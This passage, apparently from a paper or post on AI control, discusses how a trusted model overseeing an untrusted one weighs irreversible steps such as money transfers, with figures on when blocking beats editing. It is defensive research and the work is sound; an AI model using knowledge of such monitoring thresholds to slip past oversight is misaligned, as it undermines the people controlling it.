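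Finally, the overseer can consider the stakes of each step. An agent can undo renaming a variable but often can't undo a money transfer. In the three-way rule above, raising $H$ from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the point at which blocking becomes better than editing from 4.5 percent to about 0.5 percent. A trusted model may recognize an irreversible step more easily than harmful intent in the untrusted model, because it can usually judge reversibility from the proposed action alone.
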